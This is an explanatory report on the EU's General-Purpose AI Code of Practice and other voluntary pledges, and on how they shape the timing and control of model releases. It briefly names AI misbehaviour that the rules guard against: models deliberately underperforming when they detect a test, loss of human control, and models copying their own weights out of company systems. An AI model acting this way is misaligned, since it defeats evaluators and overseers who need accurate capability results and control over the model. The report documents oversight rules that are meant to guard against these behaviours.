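# Voluntary codes of practice for general-purpose AI models and their effect on release practices

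## What is a voluntary code for general-purpose AI, and what does releasing a model involve?

A voluntary code of practice for artificial intelligence is a set of commitments that AI developers choose to accept, usually at a government's invitation, about how they build, test and release their models. The main example is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU code), published on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with input from more than 1,000 companies, researchers and other interested parties, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Signing is optional, but developers must still obey the AI Act, the binding EU law behind the code, which has been in force since August 2024. The Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models. Other governments have asked developers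 for commitments without such a law behind them. For both kinds of code, the practical question is whether signing changes what a developer does when it has a new model ready.

### The models

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products by other companies. Most are large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Because generality is hard to measure, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use computing power as a stand-in. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on a large body of data takes roughly that much computing. The test is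 only indicative, and a model that can only transcribe speech does not count even if its training took ten times as much. The guidelines do not bind developers. The Commission bases its enforcement on them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the EU's AI Act authoritatively.

Stricter duties apply to a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, describes this as a model with "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower figure. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives easier development of chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and discrimination or disinformation at scale as examples of systemic risks.

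The European Commission may designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A developer whose model is above the threshold may try to rebut the presumption that it belongs in the class, but the developer carries the burden of proof. The Commission does not accept planned safeguards as grounds, because a model with safeguards still has risks that somebody must keep managing. It also treats "most advanced" as a moving standard, so a model at the frontier one year may not be among the most advanced two years later.

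### The decisions inside a release

Under EU law, most duties depend on a single event, placing a model on the market, which means first making it available in the EU in the course of business. This definition applies whether the model is free or paid, and whether users download it or reach it through an online interface. For the developer, however, release is the last step in a series of decisions, and a code could affect any of them.

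The first decision is whether to train the model at all. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10^25 threshold for training compute. The Commission expects developers to estimate training compute before the main training run begins, since they have to reserve the computing power in advance. The developer is not asking for permission, but the notice means the regulator can know about a model long before the public does.

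A company can then use the finished model internally, for its own software or research, for months before a customer sees it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats internal use as placing the model on the market when that use is essential to a product or service for others, or when it affects the rights of people in the EU. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, goes further and would apply the Act's duties to models with systemic risk at all times. It is less clear how this applies to a model that a developer never offers to anyone, because the legal definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

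The developer must then decide how long to test the model and whether to let outsiders test it too. Longer testing gives more time to find dangerous abilities, but a rival may launch in the meantime. After testing, the developer must choose whether to release the model to everyone at once or start with selected customers or researchers and expand access as it learns how they use the model.

Developers also choose which safeguards to apply. They train models to refuse certain requests, and they filter inputs and outputs and monitor accounts for misuse. These safeguards can differ between users of the same underlying model. The public may get a version with strict filters, for example, while a vetted security firm gets one with fewer.

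Publishing the weights (the trained parameters) is the hardest step to undo. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall those copies. The AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, but the European Commission explains that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

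Finally, the developer chooses the countries in which to release the model. The EU's rules apply to any developer that offers a model in the EU, including American and Chinese companies. A developer can also launch elsewhere first or leave the EU out. A European code might therefore change when a model becomes available in the EU without affecting its release date in the US.

### Slower and more controlled

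A code can make a release slower or more controlled, two effects that are easily confused. A release is slower if a given group of users gets a given model later than it would have without the code. A release is more controlled if, regardless of timing, fewer people can access the model's dangerous abilities, safeguards are stronger, or the developer keeps more power to monitor the model and withdraw it.

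A code can delay a release without making it more controlled, for example if a developer holds back a finished model for three weeks while its staff complete a risk report, then releases it unchanged. It can also add controls without delaying the launch, such as a filter against requests about pathogens that the developer would not otherwise have built. A restricted release combines control and delay, since selected users get the model on time and everybody else waits. A later public release does not necessarily slow the advance of AI. If the developer's engineers use the model in the meantime, perhaps to help build its successor, the delay affects only customers. Pacing, the deliberate slowing of the rate at which more capable models appear, therefore requires more than postponing a launch.

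Both definitions compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. Developers also postpone models because of bugs, a shortage of computing capacity or a competitor's launch, so a late release is weak evidence that a code caused the delay. Control is somewhat easier to trace, at least where a developer documents a safeguard and its reason for adding it.

### Three kinds of code

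Codes differ most in what follows when a developer breaks one or declines to sign.

A company making a pure pledge announces what it will do, as leading American developers did at the White House in July 2023. If it breaks its word, the only sanction is embarrassment, provided that someone notices. Public reporting makes a broken pledge easier to notice. Under the G7 countries' code of conduct for advanced AI, which came out of their Hiroshima Process in 2023, developers can now answer a common set of questions and have the answers published. Outsiders can then compare the answers with what the developer promised, although they are still relying on the developer's own account.

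The third kind of code, which includes the EU code, gives developers a way to comply with a binding law. A developer that refuses to sign must still meet its legal obligations. According to the European Commission, it must show by other adequate means that it does so, for instance with a gap analysis comparing its own measures with those in the code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the developer works. For signatories, the Commission focuses on checking whether they follow the code. A developer can also sign only part of the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way.

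Keeping to the code helps a developer demonstrate compliance, but it does not create a legal presumption of compliance. That comes only with harmonised standards, the technical norms that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The Commission describes the code as a temporary tool until such standards exist.

The code has also become more clearly voluntary since it appeared. The original AI Act let the Commission formally approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union", which could have made it the standard even for developers that never signed. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union removed this power in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Under the current *Article 56*, the Commission may still write its own common rules if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. The Commission and the member states' AI Board have already judged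 this code adequate, so the Commission cannot use that option for now.

### The law behind the EU code

Articles 51 and 52 of the EU's AI Act set out which models have systemic risk and how developers notify the Commission. Under Article 53, every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54 requires developers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Under Article 55, developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. Article 56 provides for the codes of practice.

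None of these articles sets a minimum testing period or requires a developer to wait for the Commission's approval before release. The EU code is more specific about when developers can release a model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories proceed with development and release only when they have determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, using criteria that they write themselves and must justify.

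Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the Commission may demand a developer's documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance, with a deadline and a warning about fines. If the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself under *Article 92*, or the Commission may appoint independent experts to do so. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators may ask for the weights, the infrastructure that runs the model and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission may also have the developer switch off any logging that would track the evaluators' activity.

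Under *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores a request risks a fine. The developer may also offer commitments about the model during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can make them binding.

All of this could come too late for a model that is about to launch, so the European Commission's procedural rules of July 2026 include interim measures. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission may keep a model off the market even before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding (one that holds on a first look at the evidence) that the developer has broken the law. This is the closest the EU's rules for these models come to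 a power to stop a release in advance. But it is an emergency power, and the Commission has little ground to use it against a developer whose documentation is in order.

*Article 101* caps fines at 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million, so a company with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and it must take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

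These rules have taken effect in stages.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties, including with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |

The European Commission treats everything a developer builds on one large training run as the same model. On that reading, an improved version released in 2026 could have until August 2027 to comply, if the original model was on the EU market before August 2025.

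During the first year, when duties applied but were not enforced, the AI Office promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. It also offered to work closely with them so that their models could reach the EU market "without delay", as the European Commission put it. The guidelines also encourage informal contact while a model is still in training, partly to ensure "timely market placement". The officials who supervise the EU code are thus trying to make releases more controlled while limiting delay. If the code slows a release, it will most likely be because a risk assessment took longer than planned or came out badly.

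## What does the EU code require before and after a release?

A developer that signs the EU code promises to assess a new model's severe risks before release, to go ahead only if it finds those risks acceptable, and to give the AI Office its reasons. The code does not require the AI Office's approval or a waiting period between the end of the risk assessment and the launch. The AI Office may first see the test results on release day, or up to three weeks later.

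These promises make up the Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. Two much shorter chapters, on transparency and copyright, cover general-purpose models of every size.

### Who wrote it, and what changed

Nine of the code's thirteen authors wrote the Safety and Security chapter over nine months and several drafts. Matthias Samwald chaired the working group on risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake the group on company governance.

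The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, had 18 commitments, two for all developers and 16 for developers of models with systemic risk. By July, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) had cut the 16 to ten, mostly by merging them, leaving 12 in total. Outside evaluation, for instance, had its own commitment in March and is now part of an appendix on testing, where it still binds signatories. Protection for employees who report risks also had its own commitment, but the final text mentions non-retaliation only as one example of a healthy risk culture. The chairs and vice-chairs acknowledged gaps in the legal protection of whistleblowers and asked the Commission to open a dedicated reporting channel.

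They also wrote that the chapter had required "difficult trade-offs", though they considered it the best framework of its kind in the world. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

### Transparency and copyright

Under the Transparency chapter, a signatory fills in a standard form for each model before placing it on the EU market. The form covers the model's licence, design, size and intended uses, the energy and computing power that went into it, and the origin and selection of its training data. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the signatory must keep the form up to date and store it for at least ten years after the first release. The AI Office can request the form by a set deadline. Companies that build on the model must get the information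 they need within 14 days, unless the signatory has a legitimate reason for taking longer. The AI Act's exemption for free and open-source models also applies to these requirements. Filling in the form takes staff time but is unlikely to delay a launch, because nobody outside the company has to review it first.

The Copyright chapter requires signatories to have a written policy for complying with EU copyright law. When they collect training data from the web, they may not get around paywalls and must exclude sites that European authorities list as persistent infringers. They must also respect machine-readable signals such as robots.txt, a file that specifies what automated programs may collect from a website. Signatories must take technical steps to make infringing output less likely, forbid infringing uses in their terms of service, and give rights holders a contact point for complaints.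 Most of these requirements apply months before release, while the developer is still gathering data.

### The notice and the safety framework

The first deadline is the AI Act's two-week notice, which applies to developers whether or not they have signed the code. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to send the notice without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the computing threshold or it becomes known that it will. A developer that uses the notice to contest the classification must still meet its duties while the Commission considers the argument.

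For signatories, the notice also starts a clock for Commitment 1, the safety framework. This document describes how the company manages severe risks across all its models. It must contain:

- the points during development at which the company will run quick additional tests, for example after a set amount of training
- the company's risk tiers, its criteria for accepting a risk, and the safeguards it would need at each tier
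- estimates of when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far
- who in the company is responsible for what, and how the company will update the framework
- whether governments or other outsiders have a say in decisions to proceed, and if so how

A signatory could answer the last point by stating that governments have no say.

The company must confirm the framework, meaning complete its internal approvals, no later than four weeks after the notice or two weeks before placing the model on the market, whichever comes first. It must give the AI Office unredacted access within five business days of confirming the framework or any update to it. Every 12 months from the model's release, or sooner if it has reason to think that something has gone wrong, the company must also review whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed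 it.

The two-week limit is the closest the code comes to a waiting period. But it applies to a document about general procedures, and a developer that confirmed its framework for an earlier model may already have met the requirement.

### Finding and testing the risks

A signatory must carry out a full risk assessment at least once before placing a model on the market. The signatory identifies the risks (Commitment 2), analyses them (Commitment 3) and decides whether they are acceptable (Commitment 4). If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process.

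Signatories must assess four risks for every model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. They must also look for other risks, drawing on a long list that includes threats to privacy, public mental health and democratic processes. For each risk, they write scenarios of how the harm could occur, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate".

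The code's rules for testing are stricter. Testers must try at least as hard to bring out a dangerous ability as someone who might misuse it. They must also guard against a model deliberately underperforming because it has detected the test. They need access, as appropriate, to the model version with the fewest safeguards, because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfil it.

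Testers also need enough time. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, republished in full online by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most risks and testing methods. A signatory could therefore defend a shorter period for a particular test. Still, this is probably the provision in the code most likely to delay a launch. A company that used to give its testers one week with a finished model would have to add three weeks to reach 20 business days, or start testing earlier versions during training.

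In addition to running its own tests, the signatory must bring in qualified outside evaluators who are financially and operationally independent of it. One of the two exceptions is for a signatory that searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. It may go ahead without them, but must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter a good deal at first, since the European Commission expects evaluators' methods to be inconsistent while the field is young.

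The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference can be a model that has already gone through the full process, or any model that was on the market before the code was published in July 2025, as long as the signatory knows it well enough and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must score no higher on tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm. If the reference later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. A cheaper, smaller version of an existing model could therefore be released with much less scrutiny, and the code's demands fall mainly on models that are more capable than the developer's previous ones.

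### Deciding whether to proceed

The most important rule for release is in Commitment 4, under which a signatory may develop a model, place it on the market or use it only if the signatory has found the model's systemic risks acceptable.

To make that decision, the developer defines risk tiers for each of the four compulsory risks. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, though the developer may add other measures, such as how the model tends to behave. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. For example, a developer might set one tier for a model that helps a trained biologist work faster and a higher one for a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and require stronger safeguards at the higher tier. The developer must then explain why using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin in case the tests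 missed an ability, the model improves after testing, or users get around the safeguards.

If the risk is unacceptable, or looks likely to become so soon, the signatory must act before going further. As necessary, it must withhold the model, restrict access to it, or withdraw or recall a released model. It must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The code does not limit how long this process may take or how many rounds it may need.

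In a comparison of the code with developers' own safety policies, the Future of Life Institute (2025) describes release decisions as the signatory's "go/no-go decisions". The code's text supports that reading, since the AI Office receives a description of how the company decided but does not approve or reject the decision. The AI Office's power to stop a model comes from the AI Act rather than the code.

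The rule covers the developer's own use of a model as well as its release to others, but in practice it provides less protection before release. The full assessment is due before the model goes on the market, and until then a signatory can rely on quick tests at the points it chose in its framework. A company could therefore use a new model internally for months with only those tests.

### Safeguards and security

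Commitment 5 requires safeguards to be robust enough for how the developer plans to distribute the model. Examples include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, and monitoring what users ask. Another is staged access, in which a developer starts with vetted users and expands access as it learns from them, or withholds the weights at first. A restricted release is therefore one recognised way to meet the code, but the developer may choose other safeguards if they make the risk acceptable.

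Under Commitment 6, signatories protect the model's weights against theft. Each signatory sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to withstand. These must include insiders, as well as outside groups without state backing that have about ten experienced professionals, several months and a budget of up to €1 million. Insiders include AI models that might try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. A signatory needs defences against government spies only if it expects such an attack, though a company with a leading model would find it hard to argue that it expects none.

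The specific measures include strong encryption of stored weights, background checks on staff who could access them, and a review at least every six months of who has access. A signatory may replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective. These duties last until the developer deletes or publishes the weights.

A model is exempt from the security requirements in Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Guarding it would achieve little, since a thief could get a better model for free. Each strong open model therefore also lowers the security that the code requires for weaker closed models.

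### The Model Report

Under Commitment 7, the developer reports its findings to the AI Office in a Model Report. The report describes the model and how the company made it, the risks and test results, the safeguards and their known weaknesses, and the reasons for going ahead. It includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can interpret the scores themselves. It also includes outside evaluators' reports, if confidentiality allows. Small companies may give less detail.

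The signatory must also set out the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. It must give the AI Office a general description of how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and how its more advanced models may differ from the present ones. Under the code, these plans may change and need not include launch dates.

The report is due by the time the signatory places the model on the market. The AI Office receives it without redactions, except where national security law requires them. To make a launch easier, a signatory may delay the report by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it supplies an interim report without delay. The interim report contains the reasons for proceeding and any news that changes the wider risk landscape, such as a training technique that makes models much more capable. The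 signatory can leave the detailed test results for the full report, so the AI Office may see the company's conclusion up to three weeks before the evidence for it.

The good-faith condition gives the AI Office some influence over a launch. A signatory that has lost the Office's trust must have the full report ready on release day or delay the launch. This is a modest penalty for a company that writes its reports while developing the model.

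After release, the signatory must update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to think that something, such as a serious incident or a better testing method, has materially undermined the report's justification. It should do so within a reasonable time. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the signatory must finish the new assessment and the updated report before making the changed version available. In either case, the signatory gives the AI Office access within five business days of confirming the update, and may again ask to delay this by up to 15 business days on the same conditions.

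For its most capable models, a signatory must also provide an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model has not changed, if a more capable model will replace it on the market in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

### After release

After releasing a model, the signatory continues to monitor how people use it. It must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules of conduct, and it may not normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

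Commitment 9 covers serious incidents. The reporting period begins when the signatory knows or reasonably suspects that its model was directly or indirectly involved in one.

| What the model led to | Initial report no later than |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
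| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting deadlines are in calendar days, and the code allows for exceptional circumstances. Until the incident is resolved, the signatory sends further information at least every four weeks. It sends a final report no later than 60 days after the resolution and keeps its records of the incident for at least five years.

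Commitment 10 requires signatories to keep technical records of the model, its tests and its safeguards for at least ten years after release. They must also publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive material. The public may therefore see far less than the AI Office does.

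Commitment 8 requires the signatory to assign four responsibilities within the company: overseeing risk management, managing the risks themselves, supporting and monitoring that work, and assuring the board or a similar body that it is adequate. A signatory can meet this requirement by following a model arrangement in the code, in which a board committee does the overseeing and the executive who monitors risk management does not also run research or product development. That executive would at least have no launch target of their own to meet when an assessment comes out badly. The commitment also covers the company's risk culture and the budgets, staff and computing power for those with these responsibilities.

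Developers evidently found some of this hard to apply. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from 28 October, covers how to interpret Commitment 8 and what companies should do first. It concentrates on the four responsibilities because they most need clarification. The analysis starts from the ordinary meaning of the text, the surrounding law and the purpose of the rules, then compares the results with good practice in other safety-critical industries and turns them into a checklist. A checklist makes it easier for officials to tell whether a company has the right people in place, but it is harder to tell from an organisation chart whether those people can delay a launch.

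### One model from notice to update

Consider a developer preparing its first model with systemic risk. The model has 200 billion active parameters, the ones it uses for each piece of text, and will train on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, roughly two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it. The total is

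6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

The model will therefore cross 10^25 operations about 56% of the way through training, after some 8.3 trillion tokens.

The developer can check this estimate against its hardware. The European Commission accepts a calculation that multiplies the number of chips, the running time in seconds, the chips' peak speed, and the average share of that speed in use. With 5,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and running at 42% of peak for 100 days, the result is again 1.8 × 10^25. Estimates may be off by 30%, but even 30% less would be about 1.3 × 10^25, so the model will almost certainly cross the threshold. Later fine-tuning would add to the total.

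Suppose the developer makes this estimate on 4 January 2027, starts training on 1 February and releases the model on 6 September. It uses all the time the rules allow, including the delay for the Model Report. In January 2028 it releases a major update that can use new tools. Ignoring public holidays, the dates would be as follows.

| Date | What happens | What the AI Office sees |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | The developer estimates the training compute | Nothing yet |
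| 18 January | Last day for the notice | The figure of 1.8 × 10^25, how the developer arrived at it, and any argument that the model lacks systemic risk |
| 1 February | Training starts | Nothing new |
| 15 February | Last day to confirm the framework | Nothing new |
| 22 February | Last day to give access to the framework | Risk tiers, acceptance criteria, planned safeguards, and forecasts of when models will reach higher tiers |
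| 28 March | The model crosses 10^25 operations | Nothing new |
| 12 May | The main training run ends | Nothing new |
| June to August | The developer and outside evaluators test the model, and the developer decides to proceed | Nothing new |
| 6 September | Release | An interim report with the reasons for proceeding |
| 27 September | Last day for the full Model Report | Test results, safeguards, outside evaluations and plans for the next six months |
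| 14 January 2028 | The developer confirms an updated Model Report | Nothing new |
| 17 January | Release of the major update | Nothing new |
| 21 January | Last day to give access to the updated report | New test results and a list of what has changed |

Crossing the threshold has no practical effect here, because the developer knew in January that the model would cross it and the notice was due ten weeks before the crossing. The crossing matters only to a developer that underestimated its computing needs, which would then have two weeks from the day it learned of the mistake to give notice.

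For the 28 weeks between 22 February and 6 September, the code does not require the developer to send the AI Office anything about this model unless a serious incident occurs or the framework changes. Those weeks include most of the training, all the testing of the finished model, and the decision to release it. A cautious developer might well share its results early through informal contact. But an official who relied only on the code's deadlines would know from January that a large model was coming, but not when it would launch or what it could do until it was released.

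The developer also has to finish a new assessment for the update before 17 January, but customers could be using the new version for four days before the AI Office could read about it. If the update made the model no more capable and no riskier, the developer might not need a new assessment.

The developer does not have to wait for the AI Office at any point in this timetable. Any delay comes from the time its own staff and evaluators need. A company that had already planned three months of testing, as this one had, might not be delayed at all.

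### Should developers set their own thresholds?

A developer may not release a model whose risks are unacceptable, but the same developer defines the tiers, chooses most of the tests, sets the safety margin and judges the result. A developer whose rival has just launched a model has a reason to place the next tier slightly above what its own new model can do. Having to define a tier that the model has not reached does not prevent this, because a developer can always describe a more dangerous model. Two companies could therefore test equally capable models, reach opposite decisions and both comply with the code.

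A signatory may also revise its framework, including its thresholds, at any time, provided that it explains the change in a log and the framework remains "state-of-the-art". It is unclear whether the two-week limit before release applies to late amendments. If it does not, a signatory could relax a tier shortly before a launch and then have five business days to tell the AI Office, by which time the model might be on the market.

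The argument for letting developers set the thresholds is that fixed ones would soon be out of date. In the statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, the chairs and vice-chairs recall that the AI Act's own threshold of 10^25 operations applied to a handful of models when the law passed. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed it within a few years, although they had written the chapter for only about five to 15 developers. A threshold based on a particular test of hacking or biology could become outdated even faster, since developers can train for a known test and better tests keep appearing. A standard that refers to the state of the art rises without an amendment to the code, which is useful because the drafters suggested regular reviews only about every two years, with emergency changes in very rare cases.

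This is a strong argument against prescribing fixed tests, but a much weaker one for letting companies decide how much danger the public should accept. A better benchmark may change the best way to find out whether a model could help somebody cause an epidemic, but it doesn't change what probability of an epidemic is tolerable. The code could have set a common limit on that probability and left developers to measure it. However, nobody can yet estimate such probabilities with much confidence, so a precise limit might have given a false impression of rigour.

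The Commission could also publish common risk tiers and revise them as technology changes, as it can already do with the computing threshold. This would be a compromise between permanent thresholds and private ones. The chairs and vice-chairs wanted the AI Office to issue ongoing guidance on how to comply, which could partly serve this purpose without a new code.

For now, the main check on a lenient threshold is that the AI Office can read it. Officials receive every signatory's unredacted framework, so they can compare the tiers and challenge a company whose limits are far looser than its competitors'. They would need enough technical staff to do this. The drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and warned that its existing staff were constantly working to urgent deadlines. Comparing frameworks also wouldn't expose lax thresholds if the whole industry had settled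 on them.

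## What have developers promised other governments about release?

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they chose themselves. No other major pledge outside the EU includes such a definite promise to withhold a model. In the others, developers mostly agreed to test their models and publish information about them. California and New York have since required much of this disclosure by law. Neither state requires developers to promise to withhold a dangerous model, but a developer that makes such a promise in its published safety framework now risks a fine for breaking it.

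### The main pledges

| Pledge | Who made it | What it says about release | Deadline | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | 16 companies by July 2024 | Test models, partly with outsiders; publish abilities, limits and safety tests | None | Nobody |
| Canada's code, September 2023 | Cohere, BlackBerry, Telus and others | Have third parties audit public systems before release | None | Nobody |
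| G7 Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Open to any developer | Test before and after release; publish abilities and limits | None | The OECD publishes developers' answers but does not verify them |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, more by February 2025 | Withhold a model if its risks cannot be kept below the company's thresholds | Safety framework by the Paris summit, February 2025 | Nobody named |
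| Chinese industry, December 2024 | 17 Chinese companies | Test models adversarially; be open about abilities and limits | None | No regulator |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | OpenAI, Google, Sarvam AI and others | Nothing on withholding; publish data on use and test in more languages | Data on use by the next summit, in 2027 | Companies report their own progress |

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House pledge in July 2023, followed by eight more companies in September and Apple in July 2024 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). The pledge contains eight promises. The first is to have both staff and outsiders test the company's models by attacking them, looking for dangers such as help with weapons or hacking. The sixth is to publish what the models can and cannot do, and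 to report the adversarial tests used to decide whether a model was fit to deploy. The companies did not say how long they would test or what result would stop a launch.

It is also hard to tell which models the pledge covers today. The first seven companies applied it to models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples. If this means the frontier of July 2023, the pledge covers almost every leading model since. If the frontier moves, a company in third place could launch a new flagship that the pledge doesn't cover. The White House changed the wording for the September group, whose promises cover any model more powerful than the company's own best, though a cheaper, weaker model would still be outside the pledge.

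President Biden's executive order on AI was later rescinded, but Wang and colleagues note that the companies' commitments were not. The companies had said they intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. A company might therefore argue that California's law has already replaced some of its promises on testing and reporting. The White House never set up a way to monitor the pledge, so Wang and colleagues had to rely on what the companies chose to publish to judge whether they had kept it.

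Canada's code goes further on one point by asking developers of systems for public use to have third parties audit those systems before release. But most of its signatories build products with AI rather than train the most capable models. The Canadian government meant the code to be temporary, until Parliament passed a binding AI law, but the bill for that law lapsed in January 2025.

Under the G7's Hiroshima code, all developers of advanced AI should test models before and after release, using both their own and outside testers, and should not deploy systems that pose substantial risks to safety. This resembles the Seoul promise, but the G7 code has no thresholds and no provision for developers to set their own, so it would be very hard to show that a developer had broken it. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025,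 but the framework does not make the code more precise.

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, made commitments through an industry alliance. They promised adversarial testing and dedicated safety teams, but did not name a level of risk at which they would hold a model back.

The New Delhi commitments of 19 February 2026 have the least to do with dangerous models. Nolan (2026) reports in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that companies agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, and to improve testing in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and Indian developers such as Sarvam AI among the signatories. The usage data is due by the next summit, which Switzerland will host in 2027. Companies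 are expected to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima framework, so it still had a role in early 2026.

Better testing in Hindi or Swahili could expose safeguards that work only in English, which would matter for a release. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh et al.), however, traces a shift in the summits' focus from existential risk at the first one, at Bletchley Park in 2023, to "secure and trusted AI" in New Delhi. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people had discussed loss of control and national security urgently in the corridors, but that the official outcome did not include these risks. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more hopeful and called it a good sign that there were any commitments at all.

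### The Seoul promise to withhold a model

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) names the pledge's first 16 signatories. They include most of the leading American developers, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, along with Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu.ai from China. The UK government's official page of the same title (2024) shows that others had joined by 7 February 2025.

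Each company promised to publish a safety framework in time for the Paris summit. In it, the company must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. The company must also describe what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It may then continue developing and deploying that model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguards can achieve this, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

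Suppose a company's threshold for biological risk is a model that could guide an untrained person through making a pathogen, and testers find that its new model can do this. The company adds a filter, which testers get past once in every 200 attempts. It then has to decide whether the remaining risk is below its threshold, but the commitments give no figure for how many successful attempts are too many. If the risk is still too high, the company can improve the filter and test again, or restrict the release to a few vetted laboratories, since the commitments allow thresholds to depend on the context in which people will use a model. The company has to abandon the model only if it concludes that none of these measures would be enough.

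A company that wanted to publish the model's weights would have fewer options, because anyone who downloaded them could remove the filter. But it could still keep the weights private and sell access through its own servers, so the promise is much more likely to delay or restrict a release than to cancel one.

As under the EU code, the company sets the thresholds and judges the results. Its home government may help define the thresholds and outside evaluators may contribute results, but in both cases only "as appropriate". The company must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess its risks and its adherence to the framework.

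The commitments also do not rule out raising a threshold after a model has reached it, provided that the company publishes the change and its reasons. The company would have to defend the decision in public, but it could launch the model.

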